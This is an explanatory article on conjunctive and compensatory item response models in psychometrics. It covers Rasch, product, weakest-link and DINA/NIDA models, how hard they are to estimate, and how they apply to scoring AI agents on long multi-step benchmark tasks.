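# Conjunctive item response models and the hardest component of a task

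## What is an item response model?

An item response model predicts how likely a particular person is to answer a particular question correctly. It does this from a few numbers, at least one describing the person and at least one describing the question. These models belong to item response theory, which is part of psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing. Test publishers use them to score exams and to put tests of different difficulty on one scale. More recently, AI researchers have used them to compare AI systems.

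The simplest item response models describe each person with a single ability. Conjunctive models divide a question into the skills it requires and predict success only if the person succeeds at every one, so strength in one skill can't make up for weakness in another. This seems to describe an AI agent that works for hours and fails because of one bad step, but that needs testing.

### The table of successes and failures

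Every item response model starts from a table. Each row is a respondent (whoever attempts the questions), and each column is an item (one unit that a grader marks as success or failure). A cell is 1 if the respondent succeeded on the item and 0 if they failed.

For AI agents, the respondent is a language model together with the software scaffold through which it acts and its settings. The items are usually called tasks, and one attempt by one agent at one task is a run. Unlike a pupil, who normally answers an exam question once, an agent can try the same task again from scratch, so a cell may hold a count, such as three successes in four runs.

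These tables can be large and incomplete. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) analysed 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks. A table of every agent against every task would have about 2.6 million cells, but the corpus contains only 415,470 outcomes, so most cells are empty. When agents have attempted different tasks, their percentage scores can be misleading. An agent that solved 60% of one benchmark has the same score as an agent that solved 60% of a much harder one, although their abilities differ. An item response model is designed to separate an agent's ability from the difficulty of its tasks.

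### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed the simplest version around 1960. It has one ability per respondent and one difficulty per item, and only the gap between them matters:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here P is the chance of success. If ability equals difficulty, the gap is 0 and the chance is 50%. A gap of +2 gives 88%, and a gap of −2 gives 12%.

The unit of this scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A gap of 2 logits means odds of about 7.4 to 1. Each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the chance of success depends on the starting point. Going from a gap of 0 to 1 raises the chance from 50% to 73%, while going from 4 to 5 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, wrote the same model without logarithms, expressing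 the odds as a number for the person multiplied by a number for the item.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents 250 tasks, with four runs per task. Each task asks the agent to audit a code repository and repair a vulnerability that nobody has pointed out to it. A Rasch model fitted to the results puts the chance of success on the task of median difficulty at 77% for the top group of agents, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the lowest. In logits, the top group's ability is about 1.2 above that task's difficulty, and the lowest group's is about 0.3 below it. The model also predicts success rates on every other task. On a task 2 logits harder than the median one, the top group should succeed about 31% of the time and the lowest group about 9%. For 66 of the 250 tasks, the estimated difficulty exceeds the best agent's ability, so the model gives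 that agent less than an even chance of success on each.

### How abilities and difficulties come out of the table

Abilities and difficulties are not directly observable, so the usual approach is to estimate them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed table most probable. This assumes local independence, meaning that once the abilities and difficulties are fixed, success in one cell gives no further information about success in another. The probability of the whole table is then the product of the probabilities of its cells.

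With the best-fitting ability and difficulty values in the Rasch model, a respondent's predicted chances of success on the items it attempted add up to the number it solved. Likewise, the predicted chances for each item, summed over the respondents that attempted it, equal the number that solved it.

Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, works through a small case with 16 examinees and ten questions. The computer program holds the abilities fixed and solves for the difficulties, shifts the difficulties so that their average is zero, then holds the difficulties fixed and solves for the abilities. It repeats this cycle until the difficulties change by less than 0.01 in total. The easiest question has an estimated difficulty of −2.37 and the hardest +2.06. An examinee with four correct answers gets an estimated ability of −0.42, which implies an 88% chance of answering the easiest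 question correctly and an 8% chance for the hardest. That examinee's chances on all ten questions sum to about 4.1, close to the actual score of four.

Every examinee with four correct answers gets the same ability estimate, −0.42, whichever four they got right. *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models* (Harris, 1989) explains that the total score carries all the information about ability that this model can use. Rasch considered this property central because it let him estimate the difficulties without knowing the abilities, and vice versa. It also connects the model to AI leaderboards. Many benchmarks rank systems by the number of questions they get right, and *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out conditions under which relying on that sum implies a Rasch model.

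The scale has no natural zero, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Each fit therefore has to choose one. Baker sets the average difficulty to zero, while Krsteski and Meyer set the average ability to zero. Numbers from separate fits are not comparable until someone converts them to a common scale. When the same 16 examinees took three tests in Baker's example, their average ability came out as 0.06 on the original test, 0.44 on an easier one and −0.11 on a harder one.

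Perfect and zero scores cause a different problem. One of the 16 examinees answered everything correctly, and no finite ability is the best fit for that person, because a higher one always fits slightly better. Baker's program drops the row. Another option is to start from a prior, a rough initial guess about where the values lie, and update it with the data. Junker and Sijtsma (2001), in *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions*, did this with 417 schoolchildren and nine reasoning tasks, two of which no child passed. The estimated difficulties of those two tasks were 12.6 and 12.4, each with an uncertainty of about 5 logits, compared with an uncertainty of 0.16 for the first task in the set. The data showed that the two tasks were very hard for these children but gave almost no information about how hard. This problem is common in AI benchmarks. *CWE-bench*, for example, tested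 eleven agents on 250 tasks, and 20 of the tasks went unsolved in every run.

Krsteski and Meyer point out that a fitted difficulty reflects anything about a task that makes agents fail, including an overly strict grader or a task that is impossible as set up. A fitted ability likewise reflects the quality of the scaffold. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, warns that ability in these models is a quantity defined by the chosen formula and shouldn't be confused with plain accuracy.

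### Discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong from weak respondents equally sharply. Harris remarks that few tests, if any, strictly meet this assumption. A second item parameter, discrimination, relaxes it by multiplying the gap:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

If one respondent's ability is a logit above an item's difficulty and another's is a logit below, their chances of answering correctly are 73% and 27% when the item's discrimination is 1, as in the Rasch model. With a discrimination of 2 they are 88% and 12%, and with 0.5 they are 62% and 38%. An item with high discrimination works almost like a threshold, but it only helps distinguish respondents whose abilities lie near that threshold.

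*AUDITA* (2026), a set of questions about audio recordings for comparing humans with AI systems, uses this two-parameter model. Success on a highly discriminating item counts for more, so two respondents with the same total score can get different ability estimates. The model also needs more data than the Rasch model. Harris gives rough minimums for the estimation programs of the time, about 200 examinees for one that fits only the Rasch model and about 1,000 for one that can also fit discrimination. An AI benchmark with a dozen agents falls far short of both, although repeated runs help somewhat.

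### When a task needs two skills

Discrimination changes how informative an item is about ability, but the model still has only one ability. That one ability seems to predict outcomes quite well. When Krsteski and Meyer compared a random success with a random failure from their table, the fitted Rasch model gave the success the higher chance 94% of the time. That figure makes the model look better than it is, because they checked it on the same outcomes they had fitted it to, and giving every task the same difficulty already reached about 72%.

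The Rasch model describes each agent's ability with a single number, so a better agent is better on every task. Yet Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that the leading agent changed from one class of security weakness to the next. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus never did. Some of this is luck, because an agent with a 30% chance on a task will fail all four runs about a quarter of the time. But agents may also be good at different things, in which case it matters how an item response model combines separate abilities.

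Suppose a task requires an agent to find the right record in a database and write a correct report from it. Finding and writing are the task's two components, and each has a difficulty of 0. A specialist has an ability of 2 at finding and −2 at writing, while a generalist has an ability of 0 at both.

| Respondent | Finds the record | Writes the report | Whole task, abilities added | Whole task, chances multiplied |
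|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist (2, −2) | 88% | 12% | 50% | 10.5% |
| Generalist (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A model that adds the abilities gives both the specialist (2 − 2) and the generalist (0 + 0) a total of 0, and therefore a 50% chance of success. If the model instead multiplies the chances of success on each component, the generalist's chance is well over twice the specialist's.

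The model that adds is a compensatory model. In its basic form, the logit of success is a weighted sum of the abilities minus one difficulty for the whole item:

logit(P) = weight₁ × ability₁ + weight₂ × ability₂ − difficulty

Spray, Davey and colleagues (1990), in *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models*, describe the consequence: a low ability on one dimension can always be made up by a high enough ability on another. The model that multiplies is a conjunctive model, which much of the literature, Spray and colleagues included, calls noncompensatory. Each component has its own difficulty and its own Rasch curve, and the chance of success is the product:

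P = P(component 1 succeeds) × P(component 2 succeeds)

Junker and Sijtsma give this product as the core of the multicomponent latent trait model, one of several named conjunctive models.

The exact figure of 50% in the table isn't important. If the whole task were about 1.1 logits harder, the compensatory model would put both respondents at 25%, which matches the conjunctive figure for the generalist. But the compensatory model would still tie the two respondents, whatever the task's difficulty.

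The models also disagree about what would help. Raise the specialist's finding ability from 2 to 5, and the compensatory chance jumps from 50% to 95%. The conjunctive chance creeps from 10.5% to 11.8%, and it can never pass 12%, because a product of chances can't exceed its smallest factor. Spending the effort on writing instead, so that it rises from −2 to 0, takes the conjunctive chance to 44%. (A more extreme version, the weakest-link rule, sets the chance of success equal to that of the least likely component and ignores the rest.)

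The grading rule alone does not settle which model to use. A patch in *CWE-bench* passes only if it blocks the attack and leaves the software working, and the agent has to find the flaw before it can do either, so the task is conjunctive by design. But if agents that are better at finding flaws are also better at fixing them, to the same degree, then one ability drives every component, and the agents rank in the same order whether a model adds or multiplies the components. The two kinds of model make different predictions about uneven agents, such as the specialist.

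Long tasks add another complication because the grader often records a single success or failure at the end. Suppose an agent completes a 20-step task 54% of the time. Each step might go right 97% of the time, since 0.97^20 is about 0.54, or nineteen steps might be practically certain and one might go right only 54% of the time. The entry in the table is the same either way. If the task had 20 more ordinary steps, the agent's chance of success would fall to 30% in the first case and barely change in the second. Forecasts based on an agent's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, rely on length alone. Do agents fail on long tasks because there are many steps, or because one step is too hard?

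## How do conjunctive models combine component skills?

The idea of a task that requires several abilities at once predates the statistical models for it. *Use of a Variable Compensation Item Response Model* (Simpson, 2005) traces it to the psychologist Clyde Coombs, who in the 1950s described a conjunctive task as one that a person solves only by exceeding a threshold on every ability involved. (In a disjunctive task, exceeding one threshold is enough.) Under Coombs's rule, someone who exceeds every threshold always succeeds, so a single careless mistake would refute it. Conjunctive item response models still require success on every component, but they replace each threshold with a probability curve, so a person whose ability is well above a component's difficulty can still sometimes fail at it.

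### A product of component chances

Sympson published such a model in 1978. (Sympson and Simpson are different people.) It multiplies one curve per component and makes an allowance for guessing:

P = guess + (1 − guess) × P₁ × P₂ × …

Each component's chance has its own discrimination and difficulty:

Pₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−discriminationₖ × (abilityₖ − difficultyₖ)))

An item with three components therefore needs seven numbers, and each respondent needs three abilities. Guessing matters most for people who would otherwise fail. The specialist who was good at finding records and bad at writing reports had a 10.5% chance of succeeding at the whole task. If the task were a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess value of 25% would lift that to 33%.

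Susan Whitely's 1980 multicomponent latent trait model leaves out guessing and discrimination, which reduces it to a product of Rasch curves. *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks* (Embretson and Yang, 2006) explains why adding the abilities seemed wrong to Whitely, who later published as Susan Embretson. Cognitive psychologists usually describe a test item as a series of stages, each working on the output of the one before. If an early stage goes wrong, skill at a later stage can't correct the answer, because the later stage starts with the wrong input. Each factor in the product is therefore the probability that a stage succeeds, given that the preceding stage did.

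A wrong final answer doesn't show which stage failed, so Whitely split items into subtasks. Her items were verbal analogies, such as "kitten is to cat as puppy is to what?" People first answered the full items by choosing from a list of options. Later they did two subtasks based on the same items. In one, they saw the analogy without the options and had to state the rule behind it. In the other, they were given the analogy and the correct rule, and had to pick the right option. Supplying the rule meant that people who couldn't find it themselves were still tested fairly on choosing, and that the score estimated the conditional probability in the formula, which is the chance of choosing correctly given the right rule.

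Each person thus produces three scores per item: one for the rule, one for the choice and one for the whole item. If the product model were exactly right and luck played no part, people would solve the whole item when they passed both subtasks and never otherwise. Two extra parameters measure the departure from this. One, a, is the chance of solving the whole item after passing both subtasks. The other, g, is the chance of solving it after failing at least one:

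P(whole item) = a × P₁ × P₂ + g × (1 − P₁ × P₂)

Suppose someone has a 70% chance of stating the rule and a 90% chance of choosing correctly once they have it. With a = 1 and g = 0, their chance of completing the task is the product of the two, 63%. With a = 0.95 and g = 0.2, it is 67%.

A high g suggests that people can reach the answer without the listed components, for instance by guessing. A low a suggests that the list is missing a component, although it can also come from luck. Embretson and Yang simulated 2,000 people and 15 items with exactly two components, and still got 0.64 for a and 0.29 for g. They drew each whole-item outcome separately instead of deriving it from the subtask outcomes, so a simulated person could pass both subtasks and then fail the item. The same would happen with AI agents, whose results vary from run to run. An agent could solve every subtask once and then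 fail the composite task even if combining the subtasks added no difficulty.

The subtasks needn't come from the same items as the whole-item scores. Maris (1995) fitted the model to data of this kind, using synonym items from Janssen and De Boeck. The two components were generating a possible synonym and evaluating whether a candidate is one. The model fitted well, and Embretson and Yang report that generation mattered far more for success than evaluation. A related 1996 study found that the balance between the two components in an item changed how strongly the synonym test correlated with other tests. Two synonym tests of equal average difficulty can therefore measure rather different things. To measure generation alone, a test designer can pick items that are so easy to evaluate that only differences in generation affect the scores.

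A model that derives its dimensions from correlations between items might have missed this structure, because correlations only show up where people differ. If the same schooling trains people in both generating and evaluating synonyms, the two abilities may look like one, even though they are separate steps. Whitely's model instead takes its components from a theory of how people do the task. That theory can be wrong, so it is worth collecting subtask data to check directly whether the proposed components predict success on the whole item.

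### Explaining the difficulty of each component

Whitely's model estimates a separate difficulty for every component of every item. These numbers don't explain why a component is hard, and they are no help with an item that nobody has tried yet. Embretson (1984), in *A General Latent Trait Model for Response Processes*, dealt with both problems by predicting each component's difficulty from features of the item:

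difficultyₖ = constantₖ + weightₖ₁ × feature₁ + weightₖ₂ × feature₂ + …

The product model predicts the difficulty of each component from the item's features, much as a regression would. An older model, the linear logistic test model, predicted an item's overall difficulty this way, and Embretson applied the same method to each component. The analyst supplies the responses and a score for each feature of each item. Fitting the model gives estimates of the feature weights and of each person's ability on each component.

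For example, a reading comprehension question about a short paragraph has two main components, understanding the text and deciding on the answer. The difficulty of understanding depends on vocabulary and syntax, while the difficulty of deciding depends on how much inference the question requires and how much of the text is relevant. Suppose the constant for understanding is −1 and each level of vocabulary adds 0.5. Rewriting a paragraph from vocabulary level 3 to level 1 then lowers its difficulty on that component from 0.5 to −0.5. A reader with an ability of 0 would understand it 62% of the time instead of 38%. If that reader has an 80% chance of deciding correctly, an editor can predict, before testing the new version, that the reader's chance of answering the item correctly will rise from 30% to 50%.

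The accuracy of the forecast depends on the features. Embretson and Yang check this by fitting each component in three ways: with the same difficulty for every item, with difficulties predicted from features, and with a separately estimated difficulty for each item. In their simulated data, the features accounted for 58% of the possible improvement in fit for one component and 36% for the other. The rest reflects differences in difficulty that the features did not explain.

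Item features can also take the place of subtasks, but only with added assumptions. In 1995 Embretson analysed an abstract reasoning test in which each item was a grid of figures with one missing. She had only the final answers. Earlier studies had shown that the number and level of the rules in a grid predicted its difficulty, which she attributed to working memory. She assumed that a second component, general control of one's own thinking, was equally hard in every item. With those restrictions, a computer program could estimate two abilities per person from the final answers alone. The two abilities correlated differently with other tests, which is some evidence that they are distinct. But separating them depends on the assumption that control is equally hard in every item, which the final answers alone can't confirm.

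In all of these applications, every item in a test has the same components. That is reasonable for a test of analogies, but a school mathematics exam might mix arithmetic questions with geometry questions and questions that need both. Embretson and Yang (2013), in *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis*, let the components vary from item to item. Such a model needs a table of zeros and ones that records which components each item requires. Psychometricians call this kind of table a Q-matrix. The entries act as exponents:

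P = P₁^q₁ × P₂^q₂ × …

Any number to the power of 0 is 1, so a component that the item doesn't require doesn't affect the product. In the finding-and-writing example, the row would be (1, 0) for a task that requires only finding a record, (0, 1) for a task that supplies the record and requires only writing a report, and (1, 1) for the full task.

The 2013 model also places finer attributes under each broad component, so a teacher can see that a pupil is weak in a whole area and which topics within it are causing trouble. Embretson and Yang applied the model to a large mathematics achievement test and argue that it may suit such mixed tests better than models that group people by the skills they have.

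### How much a strong skill can still make up for

"Noncompensatory" is a little too strong for the product model. The generalist, with an ability of 0 at both finding and writing, succeeds 25% of the time. Someone with an ability of 2 at finding also succeeds 25% of the time with a writing ability of only −0.93, so the 2-logit surplus offsets almost a logit of weakness. In the compensatory model it would offset the full 2 logits, and a larger surplus would offset more. The product model limits how much a surplus can offset, since even someone who never fails to find the record needs a writing ability of at least −1.10 to reach 25%.

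Chalmers (2020), in *Partially and Fully Noncompensatory Response Models for Dichotomous and Polytomous Items*, classes Sympson's product model as partially noncompensatory and introduces a separate family of fully noncompensatory models. Other psychometricians call the product model "partially compensatory", which sounds like the opposite. The weakest-link rule allows no compensation. Under this rule, a person with abilities (2, 0) and a person with abilities (0, 0) both have a 50% chance of success, so the first person's greater ability at finding doesn't help.

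Items in the same test can combine skills in different ways. Simpson contrasts two mathematics problems for eighth-graders. The first is about speed, distance and time. A pupil who has drilled enough algebra will recognise the type and solve it by rote, while a pupil with little algebra can reason out the answer, so strength in one skill makes up for weakness in the other. The second is unlike anything in the textbook and also involves some arithmetic. A pupil needs insight to find an approach, which drill won't provide, and arithmetic to finish the solution.

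In 1986 Spray and Ackerman proposed a variable-compensation model to cover both cases. It has a parameter for each item, μ, that runs from 0 for a compensatory item to 1 for a conjunctive one. Spray and colleagues give the formula for two components, where f₁ and f₂ are the gaps between ability and difficulty, each multiplied by its discrimination. Leaving out guessing, it is:

P = exp(f₁ + f₂) / (1 + exp(f₁ + f₂) + μ × (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂)))

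When μ is 0 the last term vanishes, and what remains is the ordinary curve for the sum of the two gaps. When μ is 1 the denominator equals (1 + exp(f₁)) × (1 + exp(f₂)), so the formula splits into a product of two Rasch-type curves. For the specialist and the generalist, values between 0 and 1 look like this:

| μ | Specialist (2, −2) | Generalist (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 45% |
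| 0.5 | 17% | 33% |
| 1 | 10.5% | 25% |

At μ = 0.5, the specialist has already lost more than four fifths of what they would lose in a full move from adding to multiplying, so an item with this μ behaves much more like a conjunctive item than a reader might expect from the value.

Simpson used the model to test a theory about why items differ. She analyzed data from a British cohort study in which 14,875 ten-year-olds answered items that required them to complete a pattern of figures. She expected items that put more load on working memory to have a higher μ, because they would leave children less spare capacity to work around a weakness. She found some support for this. In her simulations, however, she could recover the parameters adequately only after forcing the two components of each item to be equally hard, which is a strong restriction for a model meant to describe uneven demands.

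### Conjunctions between items

Like the Rasch model, the product models assume local independence between items. In *Conjunctive Item Response Theory Kernels*, Jannarone (1986) dropped that assumption and modeled conjunction between items, using a single ability.

His starting point was the Rasch model's reliance on the total score. Imagine a test of analogical reasoning, which needs both vocabulary and inductive reasoning. Item 1 is hard only in its vocabulary and item 2 only in its induction, while items 3 and 4 need both. Passing item 1 alone is then no evidence of analogical reasoning, but passing items 1 and 2 together is similar to passing item 3. Writing x for an item's score of 0 or 1, Jannarone replaces the total with

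score = x₁ × x₂ + x₃ + x₄

The model that matches this score makes the chance of a whole pattern of answers proportional to

exp(x₁ × x₂ × (ability − difficulty₁₂) + x₃ × (ability − difficulty₃) + x₄ × (ability − difficulty₄))

Items 1 and 2 share one joint difficulty, and a person earns credit only by passing both. For a person 2 logits above that difficulty, the chance of passing both is 71%. The other 29% splits evenly among passing only item 1, passing only item 2 and passing neither. The items are not locally independent, because this person's chance of passing item 2 is 88% if they pass item 1 but 50% if they fail it.

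Multiplying item scores together makes the score conjunctive and also gives it more possible values. With ten vocabulary items, ten induction items and ten items that need both skills, the usual total can take 31 values. Multiplying each vocabulary item by each induction item adds 100 products and allows many more distinct scores, which could in principle measure ability more precisely. But the number of possible products grows quickly, with more than a million combinations for twenty items, so an analyst needs a theory about which ones to include.

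Jannarone looked for such structure in 1,000 people's answers to a 50-item verbal analogies test. He tested whether the scores in every possible group of three items simply add up, as they do in the Rasch model. Well over a fifth of the groups failed at the 1% significance level. He found this promising, but the evidence for conjunction is weak. A group also fails his test if its items merely differ in discrimination. And 18% of the groups failed in a 42-item personality scale, where it is harder to see what the component skills would be. Jannarone concluded that major work remained before anyone could say whether the models were useful in practice.

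### Skills that are either mastered or not

Teachers often want a list of the skills a pupil has and lacks, which is simpler than an ability measured in logits. The models that produce such lists record each respondent's skills as a row of ones and zeros. Junker and Sijtsma present two of these models as counterparts of Whitely's model, using the nine reasoning tasks that 417 schoolchildren took.

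In these tasks a child sees that stick A is shorter than stick B and that B is shorter than C, and then has to work out how A compares with C without seeing them side by side. Some tasks use disks of different sizes or balls of different weights, and some have four or five objects, which means more comparisons, or premises, to keep in mind. Junker and Sijtsma break this down into six skills. Three of their Q-matrix's nine rows are:

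| Task | Length | Size | Weight | First two premises | Third premise | Fourth premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sticks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Five sticks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four balls | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Rasch model fitted these data well. But as Junker and Sijtsma point out, a teacher can't tell from a child's total score whether that child can reason about weight. Explaining task difficulty by the tasks' features doesn't help either, because it can show that a third premise makes tasks harder on average, but not whether a particular child loses track of it.

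DINA stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". In electronics, an "and" gate gives a 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The model first works out whether the child has every skill that the Q-matrix lists for the task, and then adds noise:

P = 1 − slip, if the child has all the required skills

P = guess, if the child lacks one or more of them

Each task has its own slip and guess rates. With a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 5%, a child who has all four skills for the five-stick task solves it 90% of the time. A child who lacks only the fourth premise solves it 5% of the time, the same as a child with none of the skills, because this strict version of conjunction gives no partial credit.

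NIDA, "noisy inputs, deterministic 'and' gate", puts the noise before the gate. Every skill has its own slip and guess, which apply to every task that needs it:

P = product over the required skills of (1 − slipₖ) if the child has skill k, or guessₖ if not

If every skill has a slip probability of 10% and a guess probability of 20%, a child who has all four skills solves the five-stick task 66% of the time. Lacking one skill cuts this to 15%, and lacking two cuts it to 3%. The three-stick task needs only two skills, so a child who has both solves it 81% of the time. NIDA is in effect Whitely's product with each component's chance restricted to two values.

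The choice between DINA and NIDA depends partly on where the errors come from. In DINA, someone who has all the required skills finds a ten-skill task no harder than a one-skill task, unless the ten-skill task has a higher slip parameter. In NIDA, each required skill adds another chance to slip. Two tasks with the same row in the Q-matrix always have the same success rate in NIDA, but DINA allows one of them to be harder. For the nine reasoning tasks, DINA has 18 slip and guess parameters and NIDA has 12.

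"Slip" and "guess" are convenient labels, but Junker and Sijtsma warn against reading them literally. Someone with all the listed skills could fail because the task is badly worded or the Q-matrix is incomplete, and someone without them could succeed by solving the task another way. In Junker and Sijtsma's data, for example, the disks differed so visibly in size that some children seem to have answered by looking rather than by reasoning. Those answers counted as failures because the scoring required a correct deductive strategy, but a benchmark that checks only the final answer would have counted them as successes.

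Treating a skill as either present or absent is crude when some tasks need more of it than others. *The Generalized Cognitive Diagnosis Model Framework for Polytomous Attributes* (2025) gives skills several levels and includes a conjunctive model in which a person must reach the required level of every skill. This model is close to Coombs's original rule, with a few levels on each scale and some noise added. DINO is for tasks with more than one route to the answer, where any one of the relevant skills is enough. *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method for Small-Scale Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* (2026) uses a weight to mix the DINA and DINO predictions, much as μ mixes multiplying and adding.

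### One task under three rules

Suppose a task requires finding a record, calculating a total from it and writing a report, and each component has a difficulty of 0. One agent has an ability of 1 at all three components. Another has an ability of 3 at finding and calculating but 0 at writing, and a third has an ability of 3 at finding but 0 at calculating and writing. An ability of 1 gives a 73% chance of succeeding at a component, 3 gives 95% and 0 gives 50%.

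DINA also requires a definition of mastery. Suppose an agent has mastered a skill if it succeeds at that component at least 70% of the time, and the task has a slip probability of 10% and a guess probability of 5%.

| Agent's abilities (find, calculate, write) | Product model | Weakest-link rule | DINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 39% | 73% | 90% |
| (3, 3, 0) | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| (3, 0, 0) | 24% | 50% | 5% |

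The product model puts the agent with one weakness slightly ahead of the even agent, because the even agent's three moderate risks combine to more than a single 50% risk of failure. The weakest-link rule and DINA both put the even agent ahead. They also score the two uneven agents equally, even though one has a single weakness and the other has two.

The three rules also differ in how much an agent gains from improving one skill. If the even agent's finding ability rises from 1 to 3, its chance of success rises from 39% to 51% in the product model but doesn't change under the weakest-link rule or in DINA. If the writing ability of the agent that is weak only at writing rises from 0 to 1, its chance of success rises from 45% to 66% in the product model, from 50% to 73% under the weakest-link rule and from 5% to 90% in DINA.

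If the task gains ten routine steps, each of which every agent gets right 95% of the time, the product model cuts every agent's chance of success by about 40%, so the even agent's chance falls from 39% to 23%. The weakest-link rule predicts no change, because none of the new steps is the one an agent is least likely to get right. DINA also predicts no change, provided the task's slip stays the same.

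The DINA column depends heavily on the assumed slip, guess and mastery line. In practice, an analyst would estimate the slip and guess from results. If the product model were true and each agent made the same large number of runs, the best-fitting DINA model with this mastery line would give 39% to the agent with all the skills and 35% to each of the other two. An analyst could easily conclude that the three skills hardly matter, even though the task requires all of them.

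## Can response data tell conjunctive from compensatory models?

Conjunctive and compensatory models are usually hard to tell apart if the data contain only final successes and failures. The specialist and the generalist had equal chances when a model added their abilities and very different chances when it multiplied. But an analyst fits both models to the same answers, adjusting each model's difficulties and weights to match those answers as closely as possible. This removes most of the disagreement between the models' predictions, except for people like the specialist.

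Take the task of finding a record and writing a report, with a difficulty of 0 for each component. This compensatory model comes close to the conjunctive one:

logit(P) = 0.65 × ability₁ + 0.65 × ability₂ − 1.1

| Abilities (find, write) | Conjunctive | Matched compensatory |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 7% | 8% |
| (0, 0) | 25% | 25% |
| (1, 1) | 53% | 55% |
| (2, 2) | 78% | 82% |
| (1, −1) | 20% | 25% |
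| (2, −1) | 24% | 39% |
| (2, −2) | 10.5% | 25% |

For respondents who are equally good at both components, the two predictions differ by at most about 4 percentage points. For the specialist (last row), the compensatory model predicts more than twice the chance of success that the conjunctive model does.

Even so, a single answer from the specialist is weak evidence. If the two models are equally plausible at the start, guessing "compensatory" after a success and "conjunctive" after a failure will be right 57% of the time. An answer from a respondent with abilities of (1, 1) is much weaker evidence. If the conjunctive model is true, about 140 of these answers shift the odds between the models as much, on average, as one answer from the specialist.

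### Why correlated abilities make the problem worse

Lopsided people are uncommon because people who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others. Suppose each ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 logit. About 16% of people are at least 2 logits better at one ability than the other if the two are uncorrelated, and about 5% are if the correlation is 0.5. The specialist's gap of 4 logits is rarer, at roughly one person in 200 with no correlation and one in 16,000 with a correlation of 0.5.

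Spray and colleagues worked out how much data it would take to tell the models apart on a 20-item test. They chose compensatory item parameters that gave realistic success rates, then searched for the conjunctive parameters that most closely reproduced the compensatory model's predictions for 2,000 simulated examinees. The two versions of the test gave almost the same distribution of total scores, with the share of examinees at any given score differing by at most 1.5 percentage points. The largest differences were among the highest scores, which were rarer under the conjunctive model. The last column below gives the number of examinees needed from each version for a 95% chance of detecting the difference at the 1% significance level.

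| Correlation between abilities | People with a gap of 2 logits or more | Examinees needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 1,678 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 3,242 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 7,466 |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 15,311 |

These figures make the task look harder than it has to be, because a total score leaves out which items a person got right. Spray and colleagues therefore also looked at single items. They imagined an ideal observer who sees a response, has all the relevant information, and must decide which model produced it. With uncorrelated abilities, the observer did better than the 50% expected from random guessing on all 20 items, but exceeded 55% on only three and never exceeded 60%. Higher correlations brought accuracy on every item closer to 50%.

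They also simulated answers from 2,000 people and estimated μ, the parameter that runs from 0 for a compensatory item to 1 for a conjunctive one. The estimates were near 0 for compensatory data and near 1 for conjunctive data, although they became less accurate as the correlation rose. So answers to individual items contain information about how the skills combine. Spray and colleagues still judged the differences too small to matter in practice, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict average performance.

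### Which component is hard?

Even when the analyst knows that a task is conjunctive, it can be difficult to tell which component is the hard one. Suppose both components of one task have a difficulty of 0, while in a second task finding has a difficulty of 1.1 and writing is so easy that nobody fails it. A respondent with abilities of (0, 0) succeeds 25% of the time on either task. A respondent with abilities of (1, 1) also has similar chances on the two, 53% on the first and 48% on the second. But the specialist, who is good at finding but poor at writing, succeeds 10.5% of the time on the first and 71% on the second. Without such people in the data, very different pairs of component difficulties can fit almost equally well.

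This helps explain why psychometricians have had trouble fitting these models. Simpson, summarising simulation research on models with several abilities, including Bolt and Lall's (2003) *Estimation of Compensatory and Noncompensatory Multidimensional Item Response Models Using Markov Chain*, reports that analysts recovered the parameters better with more respondents, more items, fewer abilities and a lower correlation between those abilities. In a normally distributed population of 1,000 people, about 157 have a gap of at least 2 logits between their two abilities when the abilities are uncorrelated, but only about 25 do when the correlation is 0.6. Tamano and Mochihashi (2023), in *Dynamical Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation*, summarise the earlier work as showing that the conjunctive model needs many respondents and that even then its estimates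 are less precise than the compensatory model's.

Bolt and Lall used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws thousands of plausible sets of abilities and difficulties rather than searching for one best set. Sets that fit the answers better turn up more often, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain each estimate is. If two pairs of component difficulties fit the data about equally well, both should appear among the draws.

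Wang and Nydick (2014), in *Comparing Two Algorithms for Calibrating the Restricted Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model*, call the item parameters of conjunctive models "notoriously difficult" to estimate accurately, and give this as one reason few researchers use these models. They compared MCMC with MH-RM, an algorithm that draws plausible abilities at random and uses them to move step by step toward a single best set of item parameters. MCMC performed better across a variety of conditions. Wang and Nydick advise caution with MH-RM when the abilities are highly correlated or when the test has a complex structure, with items that draw on several abilities. They also report that a sample of as few as 1,000 people can be enough.

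### Why the wrong model can win

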